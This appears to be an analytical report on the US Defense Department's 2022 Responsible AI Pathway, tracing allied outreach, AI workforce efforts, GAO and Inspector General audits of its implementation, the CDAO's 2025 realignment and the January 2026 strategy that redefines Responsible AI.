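Abroad, the Pathway relied heavily on the AI Partnership for Defense, a forum that the JAIC created for officials from friendly countries. The partnership first met in September 2020 with 13 countries, including the United States, Australia, Britain, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea, and grew to 16 in 2021, when Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined. The CDAO was to use the forum to explain the department's principles and how it applied them, and to hold an international workshop on ethics, safety and trust in military AI. The policy office would raise the subject with NATO, the Five Eyes intelligence partners and the Quad, which links the United States with Australia, India and Japan. The office would give particular attention to making data, software and computing systems work together.

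Many allies were still forming their views. CSET's *Responsible and Ethical Military AI*, written while the JAIC still existed, described France and Australia as having articulated positions, Britain and Canada as having emerging ones, and Germany and the Netherlands as being at an early stage. According to the paper, the JAIC was well placed to lead because the department had moved first. The department's lead was shrinking by the time the Pathway came out. NATO had agreed on its own six principles in October 2021, as Ekelhof noted in the Lieber Institute series, and Britain published its policy in the same month as the Pathway.

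The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy extended the effort beyond close partners. The State Department launched it in February 2023, so it is not one of the Pathway's tasks, but it serves the tenet's aim of advancing global norms. The final version of November 2023 has ten measures. The first, as listed by the 315th Airlift Wing, an Air Force Reserve unit, is for states to ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement principles for responsible AI. The department had adopted such principles in 2020 and begun implementing them with the Pathway. Later measures on bias, auditable methods, testing and the ability to deactivate a system closely follow the department's principles.

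The declaration is not legally binding and has no means of enforcement. More than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024, but China and Russia, the two countries whose military AI most worried American planners, had not. It may still matter among the states that endorsed it, because their officials can question one another about specific shared commitments. The partnership is better suited to exchanging test methods and other practical knowledge.

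It is unclear how active either effort is in 2026. In its 2024 statement, CDAO still cited the partnership as an example of its work to spread Responsible AI abroad, but described it as "an event" that brings allies together. Both efforts depend on American officials to convene meetings and keep the subject on the agenda, and the office responsible for the partnership has since stopped reporting directly to the deputy secretary.

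### The AI workforce

The 13 workforce lines of effort were meant to give the department enough people with the skills to do this work. The services' leads would design careers, including a path to promotion, for military personnel who spend much of their time on AI. Without such a path, an officer who takes a second posting in AI may lose out on promotion to colleagues with more conventional careers. The CDAO would recommend similar careers for civilians and write standard courses on AI's benefits, limits and risks for every level of seniority. Purchasing officials might receive new AI credentials. The CDAO would also consider requiring annual training in AI ethics, modeled on the department's yearly cybersecurity course.

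The CDAO would run the Responsible AI Champions program every year to build a network of advocates and experts in the components. Graduates would train others, so the network could grow faster than the CDAO's own staff. A champion in an Army program office, for example, could help colleagues with the toolkit before a formal review found problems. But the Pathway gave champions no power over a program, so they would have to rely on persuasion.

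Most of these tasks depend on the department knowing who works on AI. Line 6.1.1 called for a way to identify and track these people using codes in the personnel systems. As a start, the department added five AI work roles to its framework for cyber jobs in September 2022. Each role has a three-digit code and a list of tasks and skills. For example, an AI and machine learning specialist designs, develops and modifies AI applications.

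GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit published that December, found that the department still could not fully define or identify its AI workforce. Five steps remained:

- loading the codes into the personnel systems
- deciding which tasks and skills were essential to each role
- giving the CDAO a vote on the board that manages cyber jobs
- updating workforce policy
- setting qualifications for each role

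The CDAO had briefed other offices on what they might have to do, but it had not assigned the work or set a timeline, though it had the authority to do both.

When the JAIC interviewed 16 defense organizations in 2021, 11 cited the lack of a definition as a reason why they had not begun an AI workforce strategy. A later JAIC survey suggests that the boundary is hard to draw because job titles are a poor guide to who does AI work. The survey was not representative, but of the 93 civilian respondents who considered their work to be AI work, about a quarter were operations researchers, and the others included meteorologists as well as computer scientists. Some organizations had meanwhile devised their own ways to identify these workers. The Air Force had six markers for enlisted personnel with AI experience or training, while managers at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency could search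 personnel records for relevant words. These methods help each organization find its own people, but they do not produce a count for the whole department.

CDAO officials told GAO that they wanted to wait for the Office of Personnel Management, which classifies federal civilian jobs, to finish its work on AI positions. GAO replied that the personnel office would finish long before the department could, so there was no reason to delay. The personnel office then missed its target date, which makes the CDAO's caution easier to understand. Still, the CDAO could have named the offices responsible for each step while it waited.

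The department partially agreed with GAO's three recommendations, which were to assign the remaining steps, set a timeline and make its personnel plans consistent on AI. It objected that GAO had confused work roles with the government's standard job categories. GAO rejected the objection, noting that the department had not explained how GAO had confused the two.

In August 2024 the department sent GAO a plan to code the AI roles by September 2026, a date that has since passed, and to complete its actions on the first recommendation by the end of March 2027. It warned that it would need more money to set and meet the timeline. By September 2025 it had given GAO no further information. GAO listed the recommendations on responsibility and timing as open, and the one on personnel plans as partially addressed because the plans still used vague terms such as "innovation workforce" and "digital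 talent."

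## How was the Pathway received, and how much of it was carried out?

Former officials and defense analysts mostly welcomed the plan in June 2022. Gregory Allen, the former JAIC official, told DefenseScoop that it was "the right next step" and that even its modest-looking tasks were ambitious. Kim Crider of Deloitte praised its clear oversight and accountability arrangements. David Spirk, the department's former chief data officer, considered it a sign of maturity that the plan centralized a little of the testing and left execution to the components. Megan Lamberth of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, said the plan made it easier to see which offices had the most at stake.

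Several of these people were close to the work. Allen and Spirk came from organizations the CDAO had absorbed, Spirk had helped set up the CDAO, and Crider's firm advises the government. Their approval is good evidence that the plan made sense to people who knew the department, but weaker evidence that the department would carry it out.

Melanie Sisson of Brookings thought that many of the plan's ambitions conflicted with the department's isolated data and restrictive security rules. Spirk expected the department to need many people with both technical skill and knowledge of military work, because better testing would expose weaknesses that someone would have to measure and fix. Lamberth wanted to know how the department would persuade the services that the tasks mattered, and whether the plan would change how they develop and buy AI. Some experts recommended a working group where the Responsible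 AI leads could compare problems. Crider pointed out that a difficulty in one project might be common across the department.

### The overdue charter

Lamberth's question depended partly on the CDAO's authority over other offices, which remained uncertain for more than two years. Hicks had wanted a charter for the CDAO by June 1, 2022, three weeks before the Pathway's release. In an evaluation of the CDAO's work on AI strategy and policy, published on November 14, 2024, the DoD Inspector General (2024) reported that the charter and an accompanying instruction on the department's data, analytics and AI activities were still drafts in June 2024. Officials attributed the delay to the amount of coordination the charter needed and a shortage of staff in the office that publishes policy.

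The delay left the CDAO and the chief information officer disagreeing about what counted as "digital infrastructure," and each worried that their responsibilities overlapped. The inspectors also found more than 60 official documents that still assigned duties to the four organizations merged into the CDAO. The draft charter and instruction would have canceled or absorbed only six of those documents.

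The inspectors examined AI policy in general and did not count how many of the Pathway's 64 tasks were complete. Still, the CDAO was trying to coordinate those tasks mostly by persuasion, which is harder when other offices are unsure what it is in charge of.

In its reply, the CDAO conceded that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI but suggested a different cause. It asked the inspectors to write that the department's "organizationally siloed structure" might lead components to adopt AI unevenly. The inspectors refused because they had gathered no evidence of this. Sisson had a similar complaint, but about data.

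Hicks approved the charter on November 18, 2024, four days after the inspector general's report. David Edwards, an official in the inspector general's office, called it a "big milestone" in an interview with Federal News Network. The charter canceled only five older documents, so most of the 60 still needed attention.

Maher (2024), in *CDAO releases charter on AI policy and strategy*, described the instruction as "upcoming" in the week the charter appeared. GAO based its account of the roles in force in January 2026 on the Pathway, the charter and a 2023 strategy for adopting data and AI. That account does not mention the instruction, which suggests that the department had not issued it.

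### How much was finished by 2026?

GAO's report of October 14, 2026 is the fullest account of progress. The Senate Armed Services Committee had asked GAO to review how the department was implementing and overseeing its Responsible AI guidance, and the review took two years.

In April 2026, CDAO records listed 29 of the 64 lines of effort as unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The department had therefore completed 35, about 55 percent, in almost four years. CDAO officials told GAO that appointing Responsible AI leads in the components was one of the first tasks they completed.

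It is hard to say whether 55 percent is a poor result, because most of the tasks had no fixed deadline and a few, such as the yearly training of Responsible AI Champions, have no natural end. The count also gives appointing a lead the same weight as building a test framework for the whole department. GAO's findings about the people responsible for the remaining work are more worrying.

The Responsible AI Working Council, which was supposed to coordinate the plan, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed competing work, including the generative AI toolkit and a government-wide project on AI risk. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Joint Staff officials told GAO they had trouble coordinating tasks from the Pathway during the gap, and that Air Force officials, who were building their own governance structure, struggled to learn what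 other components did. In all, officials from four components described problems that the council could have helped with.

Crider had warned about this kind of problem in 2022. The council was the obvious place for the leads to share information, but when GAO reported, it still had no charter setting out its duties or how often it should meet. GAO warned that the council could lapse again.

Spirk's concern about talent also proved justified, at least within the CDAO. A 2023 memo authorized ten positions for the office's Responsible AI Division, including one for an AI ethicist. Oliverio reported that the office had filled three of them by February 2026. CDAO officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was being restructured. GAO's 2023 audit had found that nobody could reliably count the department's AI workforce.

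In February 2026 the department knew of 378 uses of AI, and officials thought the true number was probably higher. Three people could not examine them all, and the Pathway did not require them to, because it left execution to the components. But the components still need someone to maintain the shared tools, answer questions and run the council.

### GAO's survey of ten projects

GAO also asked ten components about one AI project each. They were the department's five armed services, two commands (Cyber Command and Special Operations Command) and three agencies (the Defense Intelligence Agency, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency). The projects included automatic target recognition and agentic AI, meaning software that carries out multistep tasks with some independence. EconoTimes gave these results:

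| Answer about the selected project | Components (of 10) |
|---|---|
| The component had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet | 10 |
| It had set up oversight bodies in its guidance, or begun to | 9 |
| It had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| It would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment | 7 (the other 3 did not know) |
| It had identified operational risks | 6 (the other 4 had not) |
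| None of the project's requirements aligned with the Responsible AI tenets | 4 |

The ten projects are a small share of at least 378, and GAO cautioned against generalizing from them. The survey ran from June 12 to August 14, 2025, before the January 2026 strategy, so it cannot show that strategy's effects.

Within those limits, the components had made more progress on oversight bodies than on requirements for their systems. Almost all had provided for oversight bodies, at least in their guidance, but four had no requirement that reflected the tenets. This fits the Pathway's emphasis on governance over requirements. A project without such requirements may still be safe, but testers have less to check it against.

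NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review, said some of the projects were at an early stage. A team that has barely started may reasonably not know how it will monitor the finished system, but this excuse weakens as the project approaches deployment, because Hicks's memo made real-time monitoring part of the Warfighter Trust tenet in 2021.

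Six teams had identified risks in using their systems in the field, in line with the Pathway's aims. The four teams that had identified none are arguably the greater concern, unless their projects were very simple or very new.

Two written answers relate to doubts raised in 2022. A Marine Corps respondent said that Responsible AI tools were not available on classified systems, an example of the infrastructure problem that Sisson described. An Air Force respondent said that there was not enough information about the data, algorithms or characteristics of companies' proprietary models. The Pathway's standard contract language was supposed to help with this second problem.

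GAO recommended that the CDAO issue a charter for the Working Council and address the Responsible AI Division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. It had carried out neither by October 22, a GAO representative told NPR, but only eight days had passed. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to act on GAO's older recommendations about AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

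### The CDAO loses its direct line

The restructuring that held up hiring began on August 14, 2025, the day GAO's survey closed. The CDAO had reported to the deputy secretary, Steve Feinberg, who moved it under Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg orders major shakeup in Pentagon's AI enterprise* reported that Michael's office would have "authority, direction, and control" over the CDAO.

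Feinberg argued in his memo that the move would bring AI research, engineering and deployment closer together and deliver new capabilities faster. The Congressional Research Service's *Realignment of DOD's Chief Digital and AI Officer (CDAO)* (2025) called the move "an effective demotion." It quoted Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general and the JAIC's first director, who thought the armed forces would conclude that AI was no longer a priority.

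Shanahan's worry has some precedent. The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the military, once reported to the same under secretary. Senior officials reportedly said this arrangement reduced the unit's influence, and Congress later ordered its director to report directly to the secretary of defense.

Shanahan was speaking about AI in general, and the January strategy soon showed that AI remained a high priority. The move posed a greater risk to responsible AI, because the Pathway had let the CDAO take disputes between components straight to the deputy secretary, and another official now sits between the two.

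On the other hand, Michael also oversees the Test Resource Management Center, which looks after the department's test ranges. The directive on autonomous weapons had already required his office and the CDAO to develop testable requirements together. Sharing a boss could make that work easier, if he wants it done. Mike Brown, a former director of the Defense Innovation Unit, supported the wider reorganization of January 2026, which put six innovation offices under Michael. He told Air & Space Forces Magazine (*What to Watch as Pentagon Implements AI, Innovation Reforms*) that the old collection of offices had become confusing.

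Feinberg's memo also gave Michael three months to propose changes to the CDAO's charter and 60 days to deliver a new AI strategy, according to Breaking Defense (2025). The realignment left the Department of Defense's 2024 charter out of date, because under that charter the CDAO reports directly to the secretary.

### A new meaning for "Responsible AI"

Hegseth signed the new strategy on January 9, 2026, almost three months after Michael's deadline. In it, the Department of War (2026) calls for an "AI-first" military and starts seven fast-moving projects, from drone swarms to AI agents that help plan battles. One section "clarifies" Responsible AI under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism."

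The section says the department must not use models with ideological "tuning" that makes their answers less truthful, and Hegseth includes diversity, equity and inclusion in this category. The department must also use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications." To enforce this second requirement, Hegseth gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days to put "any lawful use" language into the department's contracts for AI services. The CDAO had 90 days to create benchmarks for model objectivity.

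Responsible AI in the Pathway was mostly about the department's own conduct, such as how it tests a system, trains its users and switches it off, whereas the new strategy applies the term mostly to what suppliers build into their models and what they forbid customers to do. The two meanings are compatible, because the department can still thoroughly test a model that has no vendor restrictions. The bigger change is in how the department weighs caution against speed.

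Hegseth argues that military AI is a race and that "speed wins." He wants new models in use within 30 days of their public release, because he thinks commercial models improve so quickly that soldiers who wait months for approval will fight with outdated ones. He would rather find faults through constant trials with operators, who can report problems within days, than through long reviews beforehand. In the memo he writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," where alignment means how closely an AI system's behavior matches what people want from it. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he complained about committee cycles that last months or years.

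The Pathway's history partly supports this complaint. The plan came out about eight months late, and the charter of the office in charge of it took almost two and a half years longer than Hicks had allowed. But much of that delay came from coordination and staff shortages in headquarters, not from tests of AI systems. Hegseth nonetheless includes testing and certification among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers," and he does not estimate either of the risks he compares.

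In June 2022 Jane Pinelis, then the chief of AI assurance, had taken nearly the opposite view. She said the military needed to be better and fast enough, but not the fastest. She considered responsible AI guidelines an advantage over adversaries because they would help the United States field systems that worked.

Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, similarly told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the new strategy does not address whether operators will trust the machines. He also wanted to know how the military would check the accuracy and judgment of the AI it adopts. He otherwise saw merit in the strategy, particularly its treatment of AI as a basic technology, like electricity, rather than a separate product.

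Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) was harsher, criticizing the strategy for omitting the ethical use of AI. It argued that the "any lawful use" language would hold AI to the ordinary legal standard for force instead of a higher one. Hegseth did not withdraw the department's existing policy on human control, so commanders might interpret the two differently or ignore the older one.

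The contract language limits the restrictions that companies can impose, but it does not have that effect by itself, because it leaves in place the weapons directive's requirement for human judgment. A better reason for concern is the monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that Michael is to establish, which can waive any requirement not set by statute. The ethical principles, the Pathway and the weapons directive are all department policy, and Hegseth's memo contains no exception for them.

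The CDAO must now measure success by how fast the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use it and what it does for the mission. The department will base most decisions about further funding on use and mission impact. An unreliable system should eventually score badly on mission impact, but a rare but serious error, such as mistaking a bus for a missile launcher, could take a long time to appear in the data.

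### Is the Pathway still in force?

The department does not appear to have rescinded or replaced the Pathway. Hegseth's memo mentions neither the Pathway nor the five principles of 2020. By contrast, the department's 2023 data and AI strategy expressly superseded two earlier strategies.

The plan also remained in use after January 2026. CDAO staff were still tracking its 64 lines of effort in April, and CDAO's *Resources* page still listed both Responsible AI toolkits in September. In October, GAO treated the plan's division of labor between the CDAO and the components as current. The department agreed to give the Working Council a charter, though it could have told GAO that the council was obsolete.

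The Pathway's contents are less secure than its formal status. Hegseth ordered the CDAO to bring all existing AI policy guidance, which plainly includes the Pathway, into line with the new strategy. Unlike his orders on contracts and benchmarks, this one has no deadline. The CDAO could comply by rewriting the Pathway, canceling it, or deciding that tasks such as building test methods and training operators already serve the goal of faster adoption, as the Pathway argued.
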